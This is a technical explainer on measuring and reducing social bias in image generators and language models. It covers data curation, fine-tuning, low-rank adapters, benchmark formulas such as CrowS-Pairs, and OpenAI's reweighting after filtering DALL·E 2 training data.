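# Removing bias from pretrained models: data curation, fine-tuning and low-rank adapters compared

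## What bias in a pretrained model is, and three ways to reduce it

A pretrained model is one trained on a large general dataset before anyone adapts it to a particular purpose. Image generators and language models both begin this way, and most of their training data comes from the web. Web data shows some groups of people more often than others, associates groups with particular jobs and traits, and contains many sexualised pictures of women. Models learn these patterns, and researchers call the result social bias.

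There are three main ways to reduce bias in a pretrained model by changing the model or its training. Data curation changes the examples the model learns from. Full fine-tuning trains the finished model further and lets all of its weights change. Training with a low-rank adapter, or LoRA, adds a small set of weights and trains only those, while the original weights stay frozen (unchanged).

### How associations get into the weights

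A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that turn an input into an output. Training starts with random weights. At each step, the training program measures the error between the model's output and a real example, then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. After many thousands of steps, the weights hold whatever patterns helped to predict the data. The procedure doesn't distinguish useful patterns (bicycles have two wheels) from stereotypes (nurses are women).

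*'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color* (Ghosh and Caliskan, 2023) describes the three parts of Stable Diffusion, an openly released image generator from Stability AI. A text encoder called CLIP turns the prompt into lists of numbers. A denoising network uses those numbers to predict the noise in a noisy image. A decoder turns the cleaned-up result into pixels. During training, the developer mixes noise into a real picture, and the network has to predict that noise with the help of the picture's caption. To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise and removes some of the predicted noise at each of a few dozen steps. If most pictures with "firefighter" in the caption show men, the prediction with the lowest average error for that word leans towards a picture of a man.

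The text encoder adds its own associations, because its developers trained it separately. CLIP learned from pairs of images and captions. Training moves the numbers that represent an image closer to those for its own caption and further from those for other captions. *Contrastive Language-Vision AI Models Pretrained on Web-Scraped Multimodal Data Exhibit Sexual Objectification* (Wolfe, Yang and colleagues, 2022) tested nine CLIP models with non-sexualised photographs of professionals. In eight models, photographs of businesswomen were closer to sexual descriptions, relative to descriptions of the job, than photographs of businessmen were. Seven models showed the same gap for doctors, and three showed it for scientists.

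Newer generators keep this design with larger parts. *Lens* (Microsoft Lens Team, 2026) describes a denoising model with 3.8 billion parameters (weights) that takes its text input from GPT-OSS, a 20-billion-parameter language model. The *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (MOSI.AI, 2026) describes a similar design that uses the language model Qwen3.5-9B. Both teams froze the language model that encodes the text, so training a new denoising model on carefully balanced pictures would not remove any associations the encoder has with the word "nurse".

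Much of the gender bias in an image generator may come from its training data. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used software to label about 200 million people in a public web dataset of captioned images. The software classified about 42% of them as men and 35% as women, based on appearance. The team then measured how often pictures of women accompanied each of thousands of words for social categories, such as "sailor" and "homeowner". A straight-line fit from those shares explained about 64% of the variation across words in how often two versions of Stable Diffusion drew women. The link is strong but correlational, and those versions were trained on a larger sister dataset. The remaining third or so of the variation may come from indirect associations between words, or from the model exaggerating patterns in the data.

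Given a sequence of words, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and training raises the probability of the word that actually came next. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, followed this process in OLMo 2 1B, a small model whose developers published snapshots from all stages of training. At each snapshot, they tested whether the model gave a higher probability to a sentence such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" or to the same sentence with "diligent" in place of "lazy". The model's preference for stereotypes rose most steeply in the first 130,000 steps, about 7% of pretraining, when its general language ability was also improving fast. The preference then stayed roughly level. It also tended to be stronger for stereotypes whose words occurred together more often in the training text, and this correlation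 was present from step 2,000 onwards.

Yahia and colleagues found that ordinary post-training leaves bias in place, and they conclude that effective debiasing has to happen during pretraining. Their evidence doesn't quite support that conclusion. Reducing bias was not the main purpose of the later training stages they followed, so the results don't show what fine-tuning aimed at the bias would do. *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) has the same limitation. It traced the internal units linked to bias through eight post-training snapshots of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct and found that their distribution across the network hardly changed.

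### Four kinds of bias

Representation bias means that a group appears more or less often than a stated target when the prompt, such as "doctor", doesn't specify identity. Nizam and Davis (2026) tested 30 occupations in *Who Defines Fairness?* and found light skin in more than two thirds of the pictures for high-status jobs such as doctor and CEO. The skew can also go against the familiar stereotype. In *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models*, Hammad and Sowah (2025) got more women than men from OpenAI's DALL-E in most of their tests.

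Association bias means that a model links a trait, job or object more strongly to one group than to another. In *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) ran 3,217 gender-neutral prompts about daily life through five image generators. Women appeared mainly in scenes of care, and men in scenes of technical or physical work. An overall count of women and men won't reveal this bias, because a generator could produce equal numbers of each and still sort them this way.

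Depiction bias means that people of different groups look different in pose, gaze or clothing when the request differs only in the group it names. Ask for a woman working as a chef and she smiles at the camera; ask for a man and he plates the food. Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Strike a POSE*, give this a formal definition. Let φ(x) be a list of visual facts about the person in image x that the request leaves open. For an occupation p, the bias is the average difference between the woman's picture and the man's:

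$$\beta_p = \mathbb{E}_s\left[\phi(x^{w}_{p,s}) - \phi(x^{m}_{p,s})\right]$$

Both pictures in a pair start from the same random noise, so only the gender word can cause a difference between them. Across four generators and 20 occupations, the women were less often at work than the men and more often idle or posing. They also looked younger in 79 of the 80 generator-occupation combinations. Much of the difference in posture depends on the job. In plain portraits with no occupation named, both men and women pose, and the gap in activity appears only when the prompt names one.

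Sexualised depiction emphasises a person's sexual appearance when the user did not ask for it, with or without nudity. Ghosh and Caliskan found it by accident when they asked Stable Diffusion 2.1 for front-facing photos of people from 27 countries and its safety filter began returning black images. An automatic detector of sexual content then gave pictures of Venezuelan women an average score of 0.77, compared with 0.39 for Indian women and 0.16 for British women.

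Sexualised pictures can come from optimising for predicted human preferences as well as from training data. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) kept the generators' weights fixed and adjusted only the starting noise to raise each image's rating from PickScore, a program that predicts which pictures people prefer. The share of images that a classifier flagged as sexual rose by an average of 19% for female subjects and 7% for male ones. A developer who trains a generator to score well on such ratings may bring back sexual content that a data filter removed. *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (2025) reports some sexualised images even from a model whose training set was labelled safe for work, though the quality of the labelling is unknown.

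A model can show one of these biases without another. A generator may produce a woman every time a user asks for a woman firefighter, but Chakraborty and colleagues found that women in such pictures still tend to pose for the camera while men do the job. Equal numbers of men and women for the open prompt "a firefighter" would not rule out this difference, since the men could be holding hoses while the women have nothing to do. Counting faces in a debiased model's pictures therefore tests only for representation bias.

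### What each intervention changes, and who can use it

Data curation changes the training set. The developer filters out examples, gives some more weight than others, samples some groups more often, or rewrites captions and sentences. Curation before pretraining shapes the model's associations as they form, but it requires the developer's data and budget. Lens, a comparatively cheap image generator, took 192,000 A100 GPU-hours to train, or about two months of continuous running on the team's 128 GPUs. Its developers also cleaned their data in nine steps, which remove material such as broken files, sexual content, watermarks and blurred pictures. None of the steps concerns who appears in the pictures or what they are doing. An outsider who dislikes that choice can't change it without paying to train the model again.

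Full fine-tuning doesn't require the original dataset. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power to update the whole model can continue training it on a much smaller set of examples. That includes the model's developers and, if the weights are public, anyone else. People who can use a model only through a company's website or programming interface can't fine-tune it unless the company offers fine-tuning as a service.

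Low-rank adapters reduce the hardware needed for fine-tuning. For a weight matrix W, training leaves W unchanged and learns two small matrices, B and A, and the model then runs with W + BA. In its guide *(LoRA) Fine-Tuning FLUX.1-dev on Consumer Hardware*, Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, trains 4.7 million weights in an image generator of 11.9 billion, or 0.04% of the total. According to the company's documentation page, *LoRA*, adapter files take up a few hundred megabytes, which makes them easy to store and share. A user can also leave the file out to restore the original model, including its bias, which is one reason to ask whether adapters remove a bias or only cover it.

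The three methods overlap in practice because fine-tuning and adapters need curated data too. *Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Subramonian and colleagues, 2024) describes two projects. Esposito and colleagues trained a generator on synthetic images made from prompts that varied ethnicity, gender, age and profession. Shen and colleagues trained a low-rank adapter with a penalty that pulls the mix of people in the output towards a chosen distribution. That approach relies less on a collection of balanced pictures, but somebody still has to choose the distribution. The same balanced dataset could be used in pretraining, in a full fine-tune or to train an adapter, so developers have to decide when to introduce the curated data and which weights to update.

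Some methods change neither the data nor the weights. A program can rewrite the prompt before the generator receives it, for example by adding "Black" or "female" to some share of requests for a doctor. The Lens team says rewriting prompts is standard practice in modern systems, though mainly to add detail. Hammad and Sowah noticed that OpenAI was changing their prompts, and suggest that this is why DALL-E overrepresented women. Wan and colleagues warn that fairness instructions in prompts are hard to control and can overcorrect.

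Other methods change the sampling, the step-by-step removal of noise. Chakraborty and colleagues average the predictions for "man" and "woman" during the early steps, when the layout forms, and then follow the user's actual prompt. By their main measure, this removed 79–97% of the gap in pose, activity and objects, and took about 1.2 times as much computation. Differences in expression and clothing, which form later, shrank much less.

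### Which target counts as fair

A bias is a distance from some target, and data alone can't determine what that target should be. In *Who Should Be Generated?*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) asked each of six language models 30 times to invent a CEO in the United States. Between 77% and 100% of the characters were women, depending on the model. The target could be women's share of US chief executive posts (33.0%), their share of US residents (49.8%), or an equal split (50%). All six models exceed all three figures, but correcting to the first would make about a third of the characters women, while correcting to either of the others would make about half of them women.

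Zheng and colleagues argue against using workforce shares as the default. They reason that an invented CEO is not a sample from real CEOs, and that the real shares partly reflect discrimination and barriers to promotion, so matching them needs a separate justification. Simulating the labour market or depicting a historical scene could justify it. For open requests set in the present day, they prefer the shares of the resident population because they hold that everyone who lives in a place has an equal claim to appear in pictures and stories of it. They admit that the wording of a prompt does not require this interpretation.

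The choice of target has a large effect on measured bias. When the team kept the same outputs but replaced population shares with equal shares across categories, their measure of divergence changed by about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Gender can't account for much of that change, because its population shares are already nearly equal. The change presumably comes from attributes such as religion and ethnicity, where a country's groups differ greatly in size.

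Nizam and Davis leave the choice of target to the user. Their prompt-rewriting system offers equal shares, population statistics or some other mix, and records the choice so that others can dispute it. They accept that a user may choose a biased target. This flexibility is harder to get from a method that changes weights, because a fine-tuned model applies one target to every user, including someone who wants an accurate picture of a historical event. Wan and colleagues cite Google's Gemini, which produced inaccurate and offensive images when a push for even representation was applied to such requests.

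When the prompt names the group, population shares no longer matter and the natural target is equal treatment, so a woman engineer should look as busy as a man engineer. Applying this target requires deciding which differences are part of the request. Chakraborty and colleagues treat hair length, facial hair and cosmetics as part of what "woman" or "man" asks for, and clothing and jewellery as part of how the model depicts the person. Someone who considers a dress part of the request would find less bias in the same pictures.

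## Measuring the bias before and after

Finding out whether an intervention worked takes two measurements, one of the original model and one of the changed model. Both need the same prompts, the same random starting points and the same labelling method, because a change in any of these can shift the result by as much as the intervention does. For an image generator, the audit has five steps:

1. Write the prompts and then leave the list alone. Open prompts ("a photo of a CEO") test representation and association bias. Pairs of prompts that differ only in the group they name test depiction bias. Some prompts should cover jobs and scenes that the intervention didn't target.
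2. Fix the seeds. A seed is the number that determines the starting noise, so the same model, settings, prompt and seed give the same picture.
3. Generate images from both versions of the model and keep all of them, including any that a safety filter blacks out.
4. Label the people in the images, ideally without knowing which version made which image.
5. Compare the labels with the target and report the margin of error.

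Scores from different papers are hard to compare. Wan and colleagues reviewed 36 studies of image generators and found that most used their own handwritten prompts, with no common benchmark. An auditor also can't assume that one model's results apply to another. Chakraborty and colleagues ranked 20 occupations by how differently each of four generators drew women and men at work. The correlations between these rankings ranged from 0.04 to 0.45, where 1 would mean the same order.

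### Formulas and sample size

For representation bias, let $p_g$ be the share of images that show group $g$ and $t_g$ the target share. The bias for that group, and the total across all groups, are

$$b_g = p_g - t_g, \qquad D = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_g |p_g - t_g|$$

$D$ is the smallest share of images that would have to show someone from a different group to meet the target.

Association bias compares how often a trait, job or object $k$ appears with each group:

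$$a_k = P(k \mid \text{woman}) - P(k \mid \text{man})$$

Suppose a generator draws 50 women and 50 men for a set of household prompts, and 40 of the women but only 10 of the men are cooking. The representation bias is zero, while the association bias for cooking is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

Now suppose that 88 of 100 images for "CEO" show men. That is 38 points from parity. It is only 21 points from the workforce target described earlier, under which 67% of US chief executives would be men. The usual 95% margin of error for a share $p$ measured on $n$ images is

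$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For 88 men in 100 images, the margin is about 6 points, so chance can't explain the 38-point gap from parity. With only 30 images, the margin near parity is about 18 points, and two samples from the same balanced model differ by about 10 points on average by chance. A drop from 60% men before an intervention to 50% after it, with 30 images each time, is therefore almost no evidence that the intervention worked. Reducing the margin near parity to 5 points takes about 385 images.

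Averaging the sizes of the gaps across many occupations, ignoring their direction, introduces a subtler error because chance differences no longer cancel. A perfectly balanced generator tested with 30 images per occupation would appear about 7 points from parity. The auditor can correct for this by calculating what a balanced model would score with the same number of images and comparing the result with that score instead of zero.

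### Errors in the labels

A person in a generated picture has no actual gender identity or ethnicity, so, as Wan and colleagues point out, a label can record only how the person looks. Most audits use a program to assign these labels, and its errors can distort both the measured bias and the measured change in bias.

Suppose a program labels 95% of men and 85% of women correctly, and mislabels the rest as the other gender. It will label 55% of the people in a balanced set of images as men. If the true share of men falls from 88% to 50%, the measured share will fall from about 85% to 55%, which is 30 points instead of 38. An auditor can correct for this by estimating the program's error rates on a sample of the images labeled by people.

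That sample has to include images from both versions of the model, because the mitigation may change the error rates. Chakraborty and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5.5 to check images generated by Stable Diffusion 3.5. Claude marked the gender of 13% of the women as unclear before the mitigation and 21% after it, but no more than about 1% of the men either time. Leaving out the unclear images would therefore undercount women, and more so after the mitigation.

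Programs that classify people only as "man" or "woman" can't measure how often a generator shows people who look like neither. Wan and colleagues found that only six of the 36 studies considered more than two genders. They also cite evidence that BLIP-2, a model that answers questions about images, misjudges gender in complicated pictures, such as those with two people.

Race labels depend on which categories are chosen. Mandal (2023) notes that FairFace, a dataset of labelled faces used in bias audits, takes its categories from the US Census Bureau, which may give an audit an American slant. Skin tone avoids that problem but is hard to measure automatically. Chakraborty and colleagues tried one standard method but dropped it after it gave a reading for only 5–9% of faces.

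### Scoring language models with sentence pairs

An auditor can test a language model for bias by comparing the probabilities it assigns to stereotyped and less stereotyped sentences, as Yahia and colleagues did. Two widely used benchmarks, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, work this way.

For *CrowS-Pairs*, Nangia, Vania and colleagues (2020) collected 1,508 pairs of sentences from crowdworkers in the United States, covering nine kinds of bias, including race, gender, religion, age and disability. The two sentences in a pair should differ only in the words that identify a group. For example, one sentence describes a discovery "you wouldn't expect from a female astrophysicist", and the other replaces "female" with "male".

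To score a sentence, a program hides one of the shared words at a time and records the probability that the model gives to the hidden word. It then adds up the logarithms:

$$\text{score}(S) = \sum_i \log P(u_i \mid U_{\setminus u_i}, M)$$

$U$ is the set of words that both sentences share, $u_i$ is the hidden word, and $M$ is the set of words that differ. The program never hides "female" or "male", so the more common of the two doesn't directly raise its sentence's score. The model's bias score is the percentage of pairs in which the more stereotyped sentence scores higher, and the ideal is 50%. Three language models widely used in 2020 scored 60.5% (BERT), 64.1% (RoBERTa) and 67.0% (ALBERT).

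Those were masked language models, which learn to fill in a blank from the words on both sides. Models that generate text usually predict each word from only the preceding words, and Nangia and colleagues knew of no practical way to calculate their score reliably for such models. An auditor can compare the probabilities of whole sentences instead, but a rare name can make a sentence less probable for reasons unrelated to stereotypes.

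StereoSet usually keeps the group the same and changes the trait. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2025) gives the example "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys", with the options "soft", "determined" and "fish". *StereoDetect* (2025) describes a second format, in which the options are whole sentences that follow a context. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) explains that the stereotype score is the percentage of examples in which the model prefers the stereotyped option to the anti-stereotyped one. The unrelated option, such as "fish", checks whether the model can still distinguish meaningful text from meaningless text.

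Nangia and colleagues object that StereoSet compares the probabilities of different words, so "soft" might score higher than "determined" simply because it is more common. They also had crowdworkers check samples from both datasets, and the workers confirmed 80% of the CrowS-Pairs examples and 62% of the StereoSet ones. But the team was comparing its own dataset with a competing one, and CrowS-Pairs has obvious faults too. One of its published examples pairs a sentence about people from the Middle East with "People from the Canada smell strongly of perfume". A model with no bias about either group could give the first sentence a higher probability because its grammar is correct.

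*Blind Men and the Elephant* describes both datasets as noisy. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) adds that CrowS-Pairs focuses on American biases and that its short, isolated sentences miss any bias that depends on context. *Addressing Stereotypes in Large Language Models* (2025) warns that a good score on both benchmarks doesn't rule out bias elsewhere. A model could also score well on sentence probabilities and still write stereotyped stories.

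A score of 50% is ambiguous. A model will score 50% if debiasing has damaged it so badly that it chooses at random, or if it has strong biases that point in opposite directions on different pairs. Nangia and colleagues therefore also examined how far apart the two sentences' scores were, since an unbiased model should score them nearly equally.

The margin of sampling error is about 2.5 points for all 1,508 pairs, but about 6 points for the 262 gender pairs and 13 points for the 60 disability pairs. A small improvement reported in a single category may therefore be due to sampling error.

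### Sexualised depiction

Sexualisation is harder to measure than nudity because much of it depends on pose, framing and setting. A nudity detector identifies exposed body parts, so it can miss a clothed woman lying on a bed in a suggestive pose, or a picture that shows her chest and crops out her face.

Wolfe and colleagues measured how many sexualized images one detector misses. The detector sorts images into pornography, "sexy" (sexually explicit but short of pornography), sexual drawings, other drawings and neutral. Two researchers labelled 100 images of 18-year-old women and 100 of 18-year-old men, all generated by VQGAN-CLIP, an early image generator. They used a broader definition that included suggestive poses, sexual settings and framing that omits the face. The detector flagged 47% of the women's images, while the researchers flagged 75% and 88%. For the men's images, the detector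 flagged 3% and the researchers 9% and 12%.

The detector therefore understated the difference between women and men, at 44 percentage points compared with 66 and 76 by the researchers' counts. But it overstated the ratio, finding sexualised images about 16 times as common for women as for men, while the researchers found them seven or eight times as common. An audit that relies on a detector should report the rate for each group and check a sample by hand.

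Ghosh and Caliskan used the same detector to audit Stable Diffusion 2.1 by nationality, with 50 images per prompt. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average "sexy" score was 0.04 for prompts about men and 0.26 for "woman". It was 0.63 for Latin American women and 0.11 for "woman from the UK", although the paper's table gives 0.16 for the British prompt, the figure quoted earlier. Most pictures of American and European women were headshots, while those of Latin American, Mexican, Indian and Egyptian women emphasised breasts and hips.

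The large differences in this audit are more reliable than the exact scores. Pictures of Colombian women averaged 0.73 for "sexy" and 0.51 for "neutral". These scores add up to more than 1, so 0.73 doesn't mean that 73% of the pictures were sexualised. The generator's safety filter also blacked out 17 of the 150 pictures of Colombian, Venezuelan and Peruvian women, which probably lowered their scores. Ghosh and Caliskan let the seeds vary to reproduce what an ordinary user would see. That works for describing one model, but a before-and-after comparison needs fixed seeds.

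Sexual associations can also exist in a model that doesn't draw, such as CLIP. Wolfe and colleagues compared its embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent pictures and text) with an embedding association test. Cosine similarity, written cos, measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction. For a picture $w$ and two sets of descriptions $A$ and $B$, the test calculates

$$s(w) = \text{mean}_{a \in A}\cos(w,a) - \text{mean}_{b \in B}\cos(w,b)$$

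It then takes the difference in average $s$ between two sets of pictures and divides it by the standard deviation of $s$ across all the pictures. By convention, a result of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. With sexual descriptions as $A$ and descriptions of the job as $B$, the gap mentioned earlier between businesswomen and businessmen was 1.20 on this scale. Each set had only 20 photographs, so the exact size is uncertain.

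The team also tested whether CLIP connects emotions less strongly with partly undressed women, a pattern that psychologists have found in people. The photographs showed ten white women making the same expressions in a black shirt and in a black bra. Relative to descriptions that mentioned no emotion, descriptions of an angry person were significantly closer to the clothed pictures in seven of the nine CLIP models. Five showed the same pattern for sadness, but most did not for happiness. A captioning program built on CLIP used words for emotion about half as often for the women in bras. No comparable set of photographs of men exists, so the experiment can't show whether the pattern differs for men.

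Human raters can judge a picture as a whole, though they don't always agree. For the 2025 paper *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet*, 60 women and non-binary people in the UK rated 1,200 images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 and F-Lite, a model trained on images labelled safe for work. Three people rated each image on a six-point scale from "safe for work" to "not safe for work". About 22% of the ratings fell in the upper half of the scale. The paper describes this as 22% of images containing explicit content. This overstates the result, because the question covered both nudity and sexualisation and allowed intermediate answers. Agreement between raters was moderate, at 0.57 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

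These raters gave images of women from neutral prompts the lowest sexualisation ratings, about 0.6 points below images of men from flattering prompts, so women were not always the most sexualised group. Prompts that named supposedly unattractive features, such as a wide nose, led to more sexualised pictures for every gender. The contrast with the two earlier audits could come from the newer models, the prompts about physical features or the use of human raters. The study can't separate these explanations, and its results are not a substitute for auditing a different model.

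### Pose, gaze and clothing

The 2026 POSE audit by Chakraborty and colleagues measures visible details of how a generator shows men and women. Some of these details, such as bare shoulders or a pose for the camera, overlap with sexualisation but are not the same thing. A woman who smiles at the camera in a lab coat adds to the gap in pose without being sexualised, and a generator could sexualise men and women equally and show no gap.

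Google's Gemini describes each image in the same-seed pairs of men and women under eight headings, including activity, gaze, clothing and objects, with instructions not to mention gender. A program groups the phrases into 533 to 599 visual concepts for each generator. Gemini then marks each concept as present or absent in every image. Because the concepts come from the images themselves, the audit can find differences that nobody thought to look for, such as generators giving watches to men more often than to women.

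For each occupation $p$ and concept $k$, the gap $\Delta_{p,k}$ is the share of women's images that show the concept minus the share of men's images that do. Some of that gap may have nothing to do with the job. The audit therefore subtracts the gap $\Delta_{\varnothing,k}$ found in plain portraits, whose prompts name no occupation:

$$\text{DiD}_{p,k} = \Delta_{p,k} - \Delta_{\varnothing,k}$$

The difference-in-differences is the part of the gap that appears when the prompt names a job. Plain portraits are still needed to find other gaps. Bare shoulders, for example, were much more common for women than for men in plain portraits, with a gap of about 0.6, but the gap disappeared when the subjects wore work clothes, so an audit that used only occupations would have missed it.

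A second measure combines the concepts into one score for how closely a picture resembles the way the generator usually draws women. The table gives the average difference in this score between the woman's picture and the man's, in standard deviations. The score used there counts only pose, gaze, activity, framing and objects. The table also includes results for the team's sampling method, described earlier, which needs no training.

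| Generator | Pose gap before | Pose gap after | Job-specific gap left | Requested gender kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 0.42 | 0.03 | 38% | 95.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 0.61 | 0.02 | 28% | 99.9% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.56 | 0.12 | 42% | 98.6% |
| PixArt-Σ | 0.83 | 0.14 | 40% | 100% |

About 80% of the final difference in layout between the man's and the woman's picture was present after the first 11–25% of the steps. The sampling method, called Early Attribute Marginalization, therefore averages the network's predictions $v$ only up to step $K$:

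$$v_i = \begin{cases} \tfrac{1}{2}\left(v_i^{\text{man}} + v_i^{\text{woman}}\right) & i \le K \\ v_i^{\text{requested}} & i > K \end{cases}$$

$K$ was 10 of 28 steps for Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 6 of 28 for FLUX.1-dev. Using the man's prompt alone for the early steps would also give both pictures the same layout. But when the team started with one gender's prompt and then switched to the other, three of the four generators produced the requested gender in only 50–81% of images.

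The method reduced the job-specific gap by 58–72%, less than it reduced the pose gap. The pose gap keeps the sign of each difference, so opposite differences can cancel, while the job-specific gap adds up their sizes. On Stable Diffusion 2.0, an older method called Fair Diffusion cut the pose gap to 0.02 but raised the job-specific gap to 129% of its original size. It had reversed many of the stereotypes, so that in one pair, for example, the woman now mopped the floor while the man posed.

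Because the job-specific measure ignores direction, chance alone keeps it above zero. For Stable Diffusion 2.0, the 38% left after the team's method is within the range chance would produce. The other three generators still have a gap larger than chance would produce.

The sampling method had side effects that a count of men and women would not reveal. It narrowed the difference in activity partly by showing men at work 2–6 points less often. It also showed women wearing jewellery slightly more often and changed the apparent skin tone in about half the pairs. An audit should therefore also measure traits that the intervention was not meant to change.

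No human checked the labels in this audit. Claude's and Gemini's labels showed the same direction for every main gap on Stable Diffusion 3.5, but the sizes differed. Women were shown doing a task 6 points less often than men according to Gemini's labels, and 19 points less often according to Claude's. An auditor who switched models between the before and after measurements could mistake this difference for an effect of the intervention.

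### Quality scores and their blind spots

An intervention can also reduce measured bias by making the model worse, so an audit needs at least one measure of general quality. The usual automatic measures are FID and CLIPScore for images and perplexity for text.

FID, or Fréchet Inception Distance, compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones. An image-recognition network turns every image into a list of numbers. The score then compares the averages $\mu$ and the covariances $\Sigma$ (how the numbers vary together) of the real set $r$ and the generated set $g$:

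$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

A lower Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) is better, because it means the generated images are statistically closer to a set of real images. FID doesn't use the prompts, so a generator that draws excellent dogs when users ask for cats could score well. Differences from the real images also worsen the score, even when they are intended. If 88% of the reference photographs of CEOs show men, a generator adjusted to show equal numbers of men and women may score worse.

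CLIPScore measures how well an image matches its prompt. It is the cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of the two, multiplied by a constant, with negative values set to zero. Higher is better. It can miss details such as who is holding what, and it doesn't measure realism. It may also inherit CLIP's associations. If CLIP associates "CEO" more closely with men, a picture of a woman could score lower than a picture of a man that fits the prompt equally well.

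CLIPScore can change little even when a model becomes substantially worse at depicting what the prompt requested. On FLUX.1-dev, Fair Diffusion lowered the average score by 0.59 points, but the share of pictures in which Gemini recognised the requested occupation fell from 81% to 72%.

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts a text of $N$ words or word pieces:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right)$$

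Here $x_{<i}$ is the text before word $x_i$. A perplexity of 20 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely words. Lower perplexity is better, but it doesn't measure whether the model's output is true or whether the model follows instructions. If the test text contains stereotypes, a model that gives them less probability than before will predict the text slightly less well, so a small rise in perplexity need not mean that the model writes worse.

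An average score can also hide a decline for one group. Wan and colleagues describe a study that calculated FID separately for pictures of each gender, and CLIPScore can be split the same way. Separate scores would show, for example, whether a debiased generator draws men as well as before but gives women distorted hands.

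## Filtering sexual and abusive material out of the training data

The most direct form of data curation is to delete whatever the model should not learn. Developers of image generators usually remove sexual and violent pictures before training, and developers of language models remove pornographic and hateful text. Some of this material must be removed regardless of its effect on the model. Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) note in *Who's in and who's out?* that an investigator found thousands of images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, the public web dataset used to train Stable Diffusion. The dataset was withdrawn in December 2023 as a result.

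Filtering can also reduce one bias while increasing another. A filter that makes a generator less likely to draw sexual pictures may delete more pictures of women than of men, so the generator then draws fewer women.

### What the threshold trades away

A classifier scores every item, for example by estimating the probability that a picture is sexual. The developer chooses a threshold, removes every item that scores above it, and trains the model on the rest.

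The threshold determines how many sexual pictures the filter misses and how many harmless ones it removes. Suppose a dataset has a million pictures, of which 10,000 are sexual. A strict threshold might catch 99% of those but also remove 4% of the harmless pictures. Only 100 sexual pictures would remain, but 39,600 of the 49,500 deleted pictures, or 80%, would be harmless. A looser threshold might catch 80% of the sexual pictures and remove 0.2% of the harmless ones. It would delete only 1,980 harmless pictures but leave 2,000 sexual ones in the data.

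The harmless pictures that a filter deletes tend to resemble sexual ones, as beach photographs do, and many of them show women. Deleting them therefore changes the mix of pictures in the dataset as well as making it slightly smaller.

### DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3

OpenAI faced this problem in 2022 with DALL·E 2, an image generator trained on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures. The company chose a strict threshold for filtering out sexual and violent images, reasoning that it could teach the model more later, while making a model forget something is much harder. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the deleted images did not break OpenAI's content rules.

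To test the filters, OpenAI trained two versions of an earlier generator, GLIDE, with the same settings, one on the filtered data and one on the unfiltered data. The filtered model produced less explicit content when prompted for it. But for the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model generated more men than women, and the filtered one generated almost only men.

OpenAI suggested two causes. The dataset may have shown women in sexual contexts more often, and the classifiers may have been more likely to flag women by mistake. The company then counted words in the captions before and after filtering. The filters had cut the frequency of "woman" by 14% and "man" by 6%.

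If each caption word stood for one picture, filtering would reduce 500 pictures of women to 430 and 500 of men to 470, and women's share would fall from 50% to 47.8%. Weighting each remaining picture of a woman by 1/0.86 (about 1.16) and each remaining picture of a man by 1/0.94 (about 1.06) restores the balance, because 430/0.86 and 470/0.94 both equal 500. During training, the program multiplies each picture's error by its weight, which has much the same effect as adding extra copies of the picture.

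OpenAI's method didn't need gender labels. The company trained another classifier to guess whether an image $x$ came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, and used its answer to calculate the weight:

$$w(x) = \frac{P(\text{unfiltered} \mid x)}{P(\text{filtered} \mid x)}$$

An image with an 80% probability of coming from the unfiltered set gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4.

The method works only if this classifier is fairly crude. A perfect one would give every surviving image the same weight, because all of them appear in both datasets, and equal weights would not correct the bias. OpenAI therefore used a simple classifier that could recognise only broad categories. If the filter removes a share $r$ of all images and a share $r_c$ of category $c$, the ideal weight for that category is $(1-r)/(1-r_c)$. In the example above, the weights are 0.90/0.86 for women and 0.90/0.94 for men. These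 are 10% smaller than the earlier weights, but the ratio between them is the same.

After reweighting, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were both within about 1% of their original values. OpenAI also fine-tuned the filtered model with the new weights, and the model's pictures became much more like those of the unfiltered model on the prompts where bias had grown. OpenAI was trying only to undo the bias that the filter had added, so the unfiltered model's preference for male CEOs remained.

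The word counts also don't fully explain the CEO result. If women made up 30% of the pictures of CEOs, removing 14% of the pictures of women and 6% of those of men would reduce women's share only to about 28%. The filters may have removed a much larger share of the pictures of women in business, or the model may have exaggerated a small change in the data.

Reweighting could also skew how the model depicts women. The surviving pictures that most resemble the deleted ones should get the largest weights, and a picture of a woman in swimwear probably resembles them more than one of a woman at a desk does. The number of women could return to its old level while the pictures of them became more revealing on average. OpenAI didn't report testing for this.

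For its next generator, DALL·E 3, OpenAI relaxed its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for material such as graphic sexualisation (*DALL·E 3 System Card*, 2023). This gave OpenAI more training data and was also meant to reduce the model's bias against generating women.

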